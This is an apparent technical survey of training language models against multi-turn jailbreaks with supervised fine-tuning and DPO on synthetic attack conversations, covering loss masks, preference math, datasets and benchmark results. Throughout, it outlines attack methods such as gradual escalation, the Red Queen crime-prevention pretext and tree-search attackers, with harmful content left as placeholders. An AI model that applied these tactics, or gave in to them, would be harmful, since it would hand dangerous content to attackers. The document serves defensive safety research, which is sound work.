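# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Optimization on Synthetic Multi-Turn Attack Conversations

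## Attack conversations as training data

A multi-turn jailbreak obtains harmful content from a language model by spreading the request over several turns of a conversation (a turn is one user message plus the model's reply). Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests mostly do so when the whole request arrives in one message, but they refuse far less often when it arrives in pieces. One remedy is to train the model on artificially generated attack conversations, commonly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or preference optimization. SFT raises the probability of a given safe reply, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Preference optimization trains the model to favour the better of two alternatives, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). Both methods start from an attack dialogue, in which the user side carries out a multi-turn jailbreak. These dialogues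 are usually machine-generated.

### Why a refusal at turn one becomes compliance at turn five

The share of safe replies can drop sharply over a conversation even when the user tries no clever tactics. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this drop in three fairly small open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. Between 85 and 100% of first replies were safe, but this fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the fifty-first. The experiment used only two harmful prompts, so it shows that the decline can happen, but not how common it is.

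Multi-turn attacks work partly because safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that a safety-trained model differs from its base model almost entirely in the first few tokens of a reply. In effect, the training teaches the model to open with a refusal. Once a reply has opened compliantly, the model continues much as the base model would. A refusal is the natural opening when a harmful request is blunt, but after four helpful answers on a related subject, the natural opening is a fifth helpful answer.

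The earlier conversation seems to matter as well as the latest message. In Salmani and Lewis's long runs, the classifier rated more and more of the user's messages as safe while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the model reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have recovered. Salmani and Lewis are rightly cautious here, because a user can pursue the harmful goal through indirect wording that passes the classifier. Their design also cannot separate the effects of the number of turns, the user's text and the model's own earlier concessions, which all accumulate together.

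Studies of model activations give mixed evidence on whether multi-turn attacks work by making harm harder for the model to detect. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that the same harmful final reply looks more benign in the model's activations as more of the preceding conversation is included. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) examined activations at the end of the user's message rather than at the reply, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that harmful and benign conversations became easier to tell apart as the turns accumulated. But the direction in activation space that separates them was only weakly aligned with the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, which served as a proxy for refusal.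 The models may therefore represent the harm internally without this leading to refusal. If so, fine-tuning would only have to connect an existing harm signal to existing refusal behaviour. This is a guess, though, because the study is correlational and measures refusal only by proxy.

### Notation and a running example

Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the model's reply. The history $h_t$ is everything the model has in front of it when it writes $a_t$, including the latest user message:

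$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The notation follows *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Conversations are harder than single prompts because $h_t$ contains the model's own earlier replies, so changing the model changes the histories it will meet. *TRACE* uses this to show that, in the worst case, two models can have exactly the same loss on a fixed set of training prompts while, in some conversation, one gives an unsafe reply at every turn and the other at none. The result also applies to training on attack dialogues, since any training set covers finitely many histories. Attack dialogues can only make the covered histories more like those an attacker will produce.

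The running example is an attack dialogue of five turns. Its goal is [harmful procedure], which the model refuses to give when a user asks for it outright. In $u_1$ the user asks a general question about [topic], and the model answers it in $a_1$. The user narrows the subject in $u_2$ and $u_3$, and the replies $a_2$ and $a_3$ are still harmless. In $u_4$ the user refers back to something in $a_3$ and asks for [harmful detail]. The model supplies it in $a_4$, the first harmful reply. In $u_5$ the user asks for the remainder, and $a_5$ completes [harmful procedure].

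To make a training example from the conversation, one cuts it at a turn and asks what the model should have written there. The most thorough version cuts at every turn. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on "trajectory aware reasoning" unrelated to the TRACE of Li and colleagues, does this by extracting one example per turn, each containing the history up to and including that user message. The running example would give five training examples.

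When the conversation is cut at turn 4, SFT uses the history $h_4$ and a safe completion $a_4^+$, meaning a reply that refuses or redirects the request without supplying [harmful detail]. Training raises the probability of $a_4^+$ after $h_4$. The model's original reply is left out of the data, so SFT doesn't use the fact that it was bad.

Preference training keeps the original harmful reply. Each example contains the same history $h_4$, the safe completion $a_4^+$ as the chosen reply, and the harmful reply, now $a_4^-$, as the rejected one. Training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one than it is under a frozen copy of the model. Because both replies answer the same history, this is a turn-level pair. A trajectory-level pair instead ranks whole conversations, such as the five turns above against a version in which the model declined at turn 4 and the conversation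 went elsewhere. Some methods use no attack dialogues. Li and colleagues train on single harmful requests without prior conversation, each with a safe and a rejected reply, and rely on the effect carrying over to longer histories.

The other four cuts are less straightforward. At turns 1 to 3 the right reply is a helpful one, and training on refusals there teaches the model to refuse harmless questions. At turn 5, the difficulty is that the user wrote $u_5$ in response to a harmful $a_4$. If that $a_4$ stays in the history, the example trains recovery after a failure. If the safe completion replaces it, the user asks in $u_5$ for the rest of something the model never gave. Neither choice is wrong, but they train different skills, and a paper that only mentions "multi-turn safety data" doesn't tell the reader which one it used.

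### Where the dialogues come from

Most attack dialogues come from a loop between three models. An attacker model receives the harmful goal and the conversation so far and writes the next user message. A target model, often the one that will later be trained, replies. A judge model scores the reply for harm. *MUSE* (2025) formally describes a loop that runs until the judge finds a sufficiently unsafe reply or the conversation reaches a turn limit. In *MUSE*, the judge scores a special check reply, which the target writes after seeing both the conversation and the original harmful question, so the score reflects how much the context has weakened the target's resistance. *THRD* (2026), which tests a defence that needs no training, uses Qwen3-32B as the attacker, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B as targets, and GPT-4o as the judge. If a loop stops at the first unsafe reply, every successful attack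 it produces ends with that reply, and the running example would have ended at turn 4.

A training set also needs benign conversations. Ma and colleagues mix attack dialogues from five attack methods with an equal share of ordinary multi-turn chats that match the attacks in surface form and length. Without this matching, a model could learn to refuse whenever a conversation is long, and it would appear safe on any test made only of attacks. They apply several training methods to this data. Their SFT baseline trains on the base model's own replies, with refusals on attack turns and helpful answers on benign ones, and their DPO baseline trains on comparisons between safe and unsafe replies.

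### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that obtained harmful content, according to a judge. Safe rate is the share of attacks that received a reply the judge considers safe. The two add up to 100% only when the same judge rates the same replies. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and researchers usually report it as the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

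These definitions involve an unstated choice about which turns count. Suppose the model in the running example gives the user [harmful detail] at turn 4 but refuses at turn 5. The attack succeeded if any turn counts, but failed if only the final turn does. Ma and colleagues judge the final turn, reasoning that scripted attacks deliver their payload there. *MUSE* defines the attacker's aim as an unsafe reply at any turn. Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDialBench*, score every reply from 1 to 10 and use the lowest score for the whole dialogue. They treat a score below seven as a successful attack, so one low-scoring reply at any turn is enough.

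The any-turn rule is stricter, and it becomes stricter as conversations get longer. Li and colleagues show that if a model that has not yet failed has a probability of at least $p$ of failing at each turn, then it fails at least once over $T$ turns with probability at least $1-(1-p)^T$. A 10% risk per turn becomes 41% over five turns and 65% over ten. An any-turn ASR therefore means very little unless the turn limit is reported with it.

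Ma and colleagues replay user messages that are fixed in advance, and the model under test writes all the replies. If the model refuses at turn 2, it still receives the scripted $u_3$. An adaptive attacker would read the refusal and try another approach, as the attacker models in *THRD* and the persistent user of Salmani and Lewis do. Replay takes little compute and gives every defence the same test, but it probably overstates the strength of defences that refuse early, and Ma and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Cao and colleagues also fix the earlier replies, which they take from a conversation with another model, so the model under test never continues from its own answers.

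The choice of judge also affects results. Ma and colleagues compared six external judges, including gpt-5-mini and Llama Guard 3, on 3,738 dialogues. The verdicts correlated only moderately and differed on a substantial fraction of individual cases. Cao and colleagues report over 80% agreement between their model judges and five human experts on a sample of 100 dialogues. Even at that level of agreement, a gap of a few points between two papers that used different judges is not worth interpreting.

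Six test sets recur in the comparisons:

- **HarmBench** is a collection of harmful goals, which an attack method must first turn into conversations; Ma and colleagues use 785 such dialogues.
- **MHJ** contains 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and sorted by tactic, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes it.
- **CoSafe** has 1,400 short English dialogues in which the harmful request leans on references to earlier turns.
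- **SafeDialBench**, the benchmark of Cao and colleagues, has 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English, with user messages by human annotators.
- **XSTest** measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones; Ma and colleagues use 250.
- **MT-Bench** rates the quality of multi-turn conversation from 1 to 10. (Ma and colleagues cite the similarly named MT-Bench-101, though their 160 per-turn scores fit the original's 80 two-turn questions.)

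XSTest uses only single-message prompts, so it misses the harmless requests most at risk of being refused after training on attack dialogues. Those requests occur within conversations that resemble attacks, like turns 1 to 3 of the running example. *TRACE*, the paper on trajectory aware reasoning, describes over-refusal as particularly acute in such conversations. A model that refused every message from $u_1$ onward would get a perfect safe rate on MHJ, and XSTest would reveal this over-refusal only if the model also refused isolated prompts.

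## Supervised fine-tuning on safe replies

When a safe completion replaces the harmful reply, the dialogue still contains the earlier replies, and the developer has to decide whether the model should learn those too. The loss mask implements this choice by determining which tokens contribute to the training loss.

### The loss and its masks

For a conversation of $T$ turns, the masked loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \left[-\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

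Here $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the model's probability of giving reply $a_t$ after history $h_t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for a reply that counts and 0 for one that doesn't. A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the history and the tokens before it. User messages appear only inside the histories, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

Take the running example, cut at turn 4, with the safe completion $a_4^+$ in place of the harmful reply. A final-reply mask sets $m = (0,0,0,1)$, and the model trains on the refusal alone. An all-replies mask sets $m = (1,1,1,1)$, and the loss becomes

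$$-\log\left[\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid h_2)\,\pi(a_3 \mid h_3)\,\pi(a_4^+ \mid h_4)\right].$$

The product of the first three factors is the probability that the model, given the same user messages, writes exactly the replies that led up to $u_4$. Training therefore makes both those accommodating replies and the refusal that follows them more likely.

How much this matters depends on the replies. In the running example, $a_1$ to $a_3$ are harmless, and training on them probably reduces over-refusal because the model practices answering harmless questions in a conversation that resembles an attack. But $a_3$ also contains the material the user exploits in $u_4$, and a judge that looks for clearly harmful replies will miss milder concessions. The worst case is when a developer adds a refusal only at turn 5 and leaves the original $a_4$ in place. An all-replies mask then trains the model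 to supply [harmful detail]. With a final-reply mask, $a_4$ is only part of the history, and the model doesn't learn to write it.

Another option is to compute the loss only on replies from the first safe completion onward. For a dialogue that ends at turn 4, this is the same as the final-reply mask. The two differ if the user pushes back after the refusal and the model declines again at turn 5. The final-reply mask is then $(0,0,0,0,1)$, which trains the model only on the second refusal. That refusal is easier because the history already contains one. Starting from the first safe completion gives $(0,0,0,1,1)$, so the model also learns to refuse after three helpful answers, without training on those answers.

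### How much weight a short refusal gets

Refusals tend to be shorter than helpful answers, so an all-replies mask gives them a small share of the loss. Suppose $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have 120 tokens each and $a_4^+$ has 40. If the loss is averaged over all counted tokens, the refusal gets 40/400, or 10%, of the weight under the all-replies mask and 100% under the final-reply mask.

These shares apply within one dialogue. A training batch usually contains benign chats as well, and then the method of averaging can matter more than the mask. Suppose a batch adds two benign dialogues with 400 reply tokens each, all of which count under either mask. If the trainer averages over every counted token in the batch, switching from the all-replies mask to the final-reply mask raises the refusal's weight from 3.3% (40/1,200) to 4.8% (40/840), a factor of 1.4. If the trainer averages within each dialogue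 first and then across the three dialogues, the same switch raises the weight from 3.3% to 33%, a factor of 10.

Token counts also understate the refusal's influence, because tokens that the model already expects produce little loss. If the helpful replies average 0.5 units of loss per token and the refusal averages 2, the refusal supplies 31% of the loss from 10% of the tokens. Most of that loss probably falls on the refusal's first few words, because the opening of a reply determines much of the rest. The refusal is still diluted, but less than the 10% suggests, and the better reason to worry about an all-replies mask is that it also trains the model on the accommodating replies.

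### Where the refusal goes and who writes it

SafeMTData is an early dataset for this kind of training. Ren, Li and colleagues introduced it in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), first released as *Derail Yourself*. Starting from 600 harmful instructions, they used WizardLM-2-8x22B to attack deepseek-chat with their method ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful goal through people, books and other things connected with it. They collected 1,000 successful dialogues and noticed that harm often began in intermediate replies, which didn't yet fulfil the attacker's goal but could already be misused. They therefore had a judge model find the first harmful reply in each dialogue, turn 4 in the running example, and replaced it with a refusal generated by deepseek-chat.

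This placement depends heavily on the judge. If the judge flags $a_3$ by mistake, the model learns to refuse a harmless question. If it misses $a_4$ and flags $a_5$, the harmful $a_4$ stays in the dialogue, and the model will train on it if the loss mask includes all replies.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) introduces XGuard-Train, a much larger dataset of 30,000 dialogues that start from 10,000 harmful goals in 13 risk categories. A planner model gives each attack a persona, a context and a plan for every turn. A verifier model scores each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attack succeeded. When the score drops, an optimiser rewrites the user's message. In the successful dialogues, Rahman and colleagues replaced the harmful replies with "carefully crafted refusals". They don't say in the main text who wrote these refusals or which scores counted as harmful, so a reply that scored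 3 or 4 might remain as an ordinary assistant turn. The dialogues average 5.1 turns, almost the same as in SafeMTData, so XGuard-Train mainly adds more goals and more varied attacks.

A model fine-tuned on another model's refusals also picks up that model's wording. When Ren and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData, it learns to refuse in the style of deepseek-chat. Ma and colleagues avoid this by training on the base model's own refusals, called self-distilled refusals. One of their experiments suggests that a model that fails to refuse mostly lacks the trigger. When they inserted an explicit decision to refuse before the reply on 104 held-out attack turns, untrained models answered safely every time. A model can therefore write suitable refusals once something outside the conversation tells it to refuse. Training on its own refusals should change its style less, although it will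 also reinforce any flaws in how the model refuses. Self-distillation doesn't by itself change the earlier turns, so the model may still be training on conversation histories it did not write.

The amount of benign data also differs. Ren and colleagues use two parts of UltraChat, a set of ordinary multi-turn chats, for each part of safety data. Ma and colleagues use equal parts of benign and safety data. Rahman and colleagues train on a 14,000-dialogue subset of XGuard-Train and describe the mixture as Tulu-Mix, a general instruction dataset, "combined with" XGuard-Train in a 1:2 ratio. Read literally, that means about 7,000 benign examples. But they cite the same precedent as Ren and colleagues, who use more benign data than safety data. If Rahman and colleagues did the same, they used 28,000 benign examples.

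It is unclear whether the models trained on SafeMTData and XGuard-Train learned only the refusals or the accommodating replies too, because neither Ren and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues state in their main text which replies carry loss. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeat the SafeMTData recipe with the same 1:2 mixture, but their description of this baseline doesn't specify a loss mask either. Ma and colleagues apply gradients only to the final reply in their reinforcement learning runs, but their description of the SFT baseline covers only the data.

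### Attack success before and after training

The table gives ASR in percent. MUSE-A is the attack from *MUSE*, and Crescendo is an older attack that escalates from harmless questions. The attacker from He and colleagues is a small model they trained by reinforcement learning.

| Study and model | Attack | Before | After SafeMTData | After XGuard-Train |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ren and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 78 | 32 | – |
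| Ren and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Crescendo | 24 | 12 | – |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 47.2 | 3.1 | – |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-A | 51.6 | 9.4 | – |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | their own attacker | 87.8 | 28.3 | – |
| Rahman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | X-Teaming | 80.5 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | ActorAttack | 44.0 | 8.9 | 18.9 |
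| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 79.2 | 77.4 | 40.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 21.4 | 8.8 | 18.2 |

The "before" column describes different kinds of models across the papers. Ren and colleagues and He and colleagues use the released chat model, so the change includes the effects of both UltraChat and the refusals. Rahman and colleagues start from a model trained on Tulu-Mix alone, which is the better control.

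The X-Teaming results for the trained Llama-3.1-8B models, 49.1% and 22.6%, come from the text of the paper. Its results table has 93.7% and 52.2% instead, with a note that these come from a stronger attack, with 50 plans per goal and up to ten turns. The 80.5% has no such note, so the figures in the text are presumably the fair comparison, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets. For Crescendo, Ren and colleagues report 24% on the untrained Llama-3-8B in their fine-tuning experiment but 60% in their main comparison of attacks. Rahman and colleagues list the 60% beside the 12% for the trained model, which makes SafeMTData look far more effective against Crescendo than the drop from 24% to 12% does.

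All nine comparisons show a reduction, so SFT on attack dialogues works to some extent. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, each dataset protects best against the attack that generated it. SafeMTData does better against ActorAttack on both models, and XGuard-Train does better against X-Teaming. On Qwen2.5-7B the protection hardly transfers. SafeMTData lowers X-Teaming's success rate by less than two points, and XGuard-Train lowers ActorAttack's by about three. Rahman and colleagues conclude that SafeMTData overfits to ActorAttack. Their results suggest a similar, if weaker, problem with XGuard-Train, despite its size and variety.

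He and colleagues found better transfer. Fine-tuning on SafeMTData cut the success rates of two attacks that were not used to build the dataset by 42 and 60 points. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the attack budget. He and colleagues allow one attempt of at most five turns per goal, while X-Teaming tries many plans and rewrites messages that fail. Rahman and colleagues measured the effect of the budget on a Llama-3-8B that they had trained on SafeMTData. With ten plans per goal and no rewriting, ASR rose from 19.5% to 92.7% as the turn limit increased from two to eight (the percentages fit a test set of only 41 goals, so small differences mean little). ASR after fine-tuning depends on the attacker as well as the model, so a drop measured against a weak attacker is little evidence of a drop against a persistent one.

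More data from the same attack also seems to add little. When Ren and colleagues doubled their safety data from 500 to 1,000 dialogues, ASR fell by only two more points on each attack. Their 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. SafeMTData has become a baseline for newer methods, and X-Teaming, with its standard settings, succeeded against the SafeMTData-trained Llama-3-8B in 91.8% of cases.

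Training on long attacks doesn't necessarily help with short ones, either. On plain harmful requests from the WildGuard test set, ASR rose after every one of these fine-tuning runs that reported it. It rose from 3.9 to 9.0% in He and colleagues' experiments, and by a smaller 0.6 to 3.1 points in Rahman and colleagues'. An all-replies mask could explain this, because it would train the model on accommodating replies to an attacker. The UltraChat data that He and colleagues used could also have weakened existing refusals. Benign data is a less likely explanation for Rahman and colleagues' results, since their baseline was trained on it too, but their increases are small enough that they may be noise.

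### What imitation leaves out

The training example doesn't include the harmful reply, so the loss depends only on the probability of the safe one. Suppose we treat each whole reply as a single choice, and the model gives the safe reply $a_4^+$ a probability of 0.3. The loss is $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.2$ however the other 0.7 is distributed. The attack almost always fails if the 0.7 is spread over other refusals, but it succeeds 70% of the time if all of it goes to the harmful reply $a_4^-$.

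SFT does push against the harmful reply indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If the model would open with compliance 90% of the time, making the refusal's first token more likely mostly takes probability away from that compliant opening. But this pressure acts only where the two replies diverge. Assuming they differ from the first token on, the probability of the harmful reply splits into

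$$\pi(a_4^- \mid h_4) = \pi(\text{opening} \mid h_4)\;\pi(\text{rest} \mid h_4, \text{opening}).$$

Training on $a_4^+$ lowers the first factor. The second factor doesn't appear in the loss, since every later token in the example follows a refusing opening. If an attacker gets the model past the opening, the rest of the harmful reply may be about as likely as before. The loss also treats every alternative to the target alike, so it lowers the probability of an equally good refusal in different words along with that of the harmful reply.

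Ma and colleagues make the related objection that a model trained only on safe replies learns their form but never learns to decide explicitly whether the conversation is harmful. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from their own reinforcement learning method, in which the model writes down a decision before replying. Removing only that decision reduced safety on every test set. The objection also seems slightly too strong for SFT with a benign mixture, where the model has to refuse in some conversations and help in others, and can learn from the contrast between them. However, the model never compares a good and a bad reply to the same history, even though the developer had both before discarding the harmful one.

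## Preference pairs at a single turn

A preference pair includes the harmful reply that SFT discards. In the running example, DPO trains the model on the difference between the chosen reply $a_4^+$ and the rejected reply $a_4^-$, both of which answer $h_4$.

### From a reward to a loss

DPO is a shortcut through an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, developers collect people's comparisons between replies, fit a separate reward model that predicts those preferences, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. They start from the same goal as the older procedure, which is a high reward $r$ minus a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

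$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)}\left[r(h,a)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h)\right).$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every reply, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

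This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(h,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each probability under the best model $\pi^*$ is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(h)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This model is optimal because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(h) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

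The obstacle is $Z(h)$, a sum over every possible reply, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get around it by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(h,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h).$$

They then use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that $a^+$ beats $a^-$ is $\sigma(r(h,a^+) - r(h,a^-))$, with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both replies answer the same history, so $\beta \log Z(h)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a developer can compute. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

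$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid h)} - \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid h)}\right].$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and the two logarithms are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected replies. The penalty no longer has its own term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it is implicit in the use of the reference model.

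The cancellation depends on the shared history. Two conversations that split at turn 2 have different histories at turn 4 and therefore different values of $Z$, which complicates the use of whole conversations as preference pairs.

### A worked case

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratio of the chosen reply is $+2$, and the log-ratio of the rejected reply is $-3$. The chosen reply is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

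The gradient determines how hard this pair still pulls on the model:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \log \pi(a^+ \mid h) - \nabla \log \pi(a^- \mid h)\right].$$

A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Here the weight is $0.1 \times 0.378 = 0.038$. The table lists this case and three others with the same $\beta$.

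| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.038 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.062 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical. As the margin grows, the weight shrinks, so training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly, like the one in the last row. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

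The third row has the same loss as the second, even though the chosen reply has become less likely than it was at the start. This is because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected replies. If both become less likely, other replies become more likely, and the loss doesn't control whether those are safe. By contrast, the SFT loss on a safe completion falls only when that completion becomes more likely.

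A larger $\beta$ gives each pair more weight at first, but the weight falls faster as the gap between the log-ratios grows. The starting weight is 0.2 with $\beta = 0.4$ and 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$. By the time the gap reaches 10, the weight has fallen to 0.007 with $\beta = 0.4$ and 0.027 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Safety pairs also fit poorly with the derivation's Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that preferences are probabilistic and people sometimes choose the reply with the lower reward. When the developer always marks the refusal as better than the harmful reply, no finite reward margin minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the margin widens. How far the model moves from its reference then depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, as well as on $\beta$.

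### What a turn-level pair leaves alone

The earlier replies in the conversation receive no direct loss. Suppose the developer tried to train on them anyway by adding up the log-ratios of every reply. Writing $\ell$ for a log-ratio, the gap would be

$$\left[\ell(a_1)+\ell(a_2)+\ell(a_3)+\ell(a_4^+)\right] - \left[\ell(a_1)+\ell(a_2)+\ell(a_3)+\ell(a_4^-)\right] = \ell(a_4^+) - \ell(a_4^-).$$

The first three terms are the same on both sides and disappear. The choice between an all-replies mask and a final-reply mask, which matters so much for SFT, makes no difference here. (It would if the trainer divided each sum by the length of the conversation, since the two versions differ in length.)

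This avoids training the model to produce the accommodating replies that led up to $u_4$, but it also doesn't train the model to write them differently. Even if $a_3$ contains the material that the user exploits in $u_4$, the pair includes $a_3$ only as fixed context. Training at turn 4 may well change what the model writes at turn 3, because the same parameters produce both replies, but the loss doesn't determine the direction of that change. A developer who wants a different $a_3$ needs a pair at turn 3.

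The preference pair covers the part of the harmful reply that SFT misses, which is everything after the compliant opening. In DPO, the log-probability of $a_4^-$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the opening and the rest of the reply, and the gradient lowers both. But the loss depends only on the sum. In the worked case, the log-ratio of $-3$ could come entirely from the opening becoming a twentieth as likely, with the rest of the reply as likely as before, given the opening. The weight on the pair would still have fallen. DPO can therefore make a model less likely to continue a harmful reply it has already begun, but a low loss doesn't prove that it has.

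### Red Queen Guard

*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early dataset of such pairs, Red Queen Guard, built from the paper's own attack. In that attack, the user asks for [harmful plan] on the pretext of preventing someone else's crime. Jiang and colleagues combined 40 scenarios with 1,400 harmful actions in 14 categories to make 56,000 attack dialogues. The 40 scenarios appear to be ten settings in four lengths, including a version that fits into one message. If so, about a quarter of the data labelled multi-turn has only one turn.

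The training set contains 20 successful attacks from each combination of scenario and category, or 11,200 in total. The rejected reply is Llama-3.1-70B's harmful one. The chosen reply comes from the larger Llama-3.1-405B, which was told of the harmful intent and instructed to refuse, explain why the action is illegal, and relate the answer to the user's claimed occupation or relationship.

Jiang and colleagues then trained three Llama 3.1 models with DPO for three epochs (passes through the data), using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They describe no SFT stage before DPO. This departs from the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, who sample both replies from the reference model where possible and otherwise first fine-tune it on the chosen replies so that it better matches the data. In Red Queen Guard, the 70B model wrote only rejected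 replies, the 405B model wrote only chosen ones, and the 8B model wrote neither.

The mismatch can matter because DPO lowers the probability of one particular harmful text. If the model being trained would almost never have written that text, this helps little unless it also lowers the probability of the harmful replies the model would actually write. Using text generated by the model being trained, called on-policy data, avoids this problem.

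The mismatch did little visible harm on Jiang and colleagues' own test, where ASR fell from 19.8 to 1.2% for the 8B model, from 37.9 to 1.3% for the 70B model and from 50.2 to 0.1% for the 405B model. The abstract gives an ASR below 1%, which is true only of the largest model. The starting figures are also slightly off, because they match the averages from the full evaluation, whereas the trained models were tested on a sample of 5,539 attacks. In addition, 19.8% is the main evaluation's result for Llama-3-8B, not Llama-3.1-8B. Neither problem could explain drops of this size.

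A more serious limitation is the test's similarity to the training data. The training and test dialogues don't overlap, but the training set draws on all 40 scenarios. A model could score well by learning to recognise a user who claims to be preventing a crime and then asks for the plan. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the trained models on any other multi-turn attack, so their result is only weak evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks in general.

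Jiang and colleagues also didn't test how the models respond to sincere users. Someone who really fears that a relative is planning a crime would begin the conversation much as an attacker would, and every chosen reply in the dataset is a refusal. The researchers did test general ability on MMLU-Pro, a set of reasoning questions, and instruction-following on AlpacaEval, but neither benchmark targets conversations of this kind. MMLU-Pro scores moved by at most 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval, the 8B model lost 1.8 points and the other two gained slightly.

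In a side experiment, Jiang and colleagues added 11,500 ordinary harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences, and the 70B model's ASR was 26.0% instead of 1.3%. The added pairs undid most of the protection, although they were also about safety. Jiang and colleagues suggest that human annotators followed no consistent standard and that the two datasets conflict. Whatever the reason, pairs that work well alone may not work in the kind of mixture a developer would use in practice.

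### MUSE-D and the turns before the harm

Red Queen Guard trains the model only on the reply that completes the attack. MUSE-D, the defence in *MUSE*, adds pairs from earlier turns. It finds them with the paper's attack, MUSE-A, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore many versions of a conversation. Each node of the search tree is a conversation so far, and each branch is a possible next move by the attacker. The search plays the conversation forward from a branch, scores the result 1 if the jailbreak succeeds and 0 if it fails, then adds that score to every branch along the path.

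For each branch, $N$ is the number of visits and $Q$ is the number of successes, so $Q/N$ is the share of visits that led to a jailbreak. If the search passes through $u_3$ eight times and six of those conversations end in a jailbreak, the ratio is 0.75, even though $a_3$ itself is harmless. MUSE-D treats a turn as high-risk when the ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

For pairs at the end of successful attacks, MUSE-D appends the original harmful question, stated directly, to the conversation and uses the model's unsafe answer as the rejected reply. In the running example, the history would end with a direct request for [harmful procedure] instead of the indirect $u_5$. These pairs train the model to refuse a direct request after a conversation that has made it more likely to comply. Pairs from high-risk turns keep the attacker's actual message and the model's actual reply, so only they train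 the model on indirect requests.

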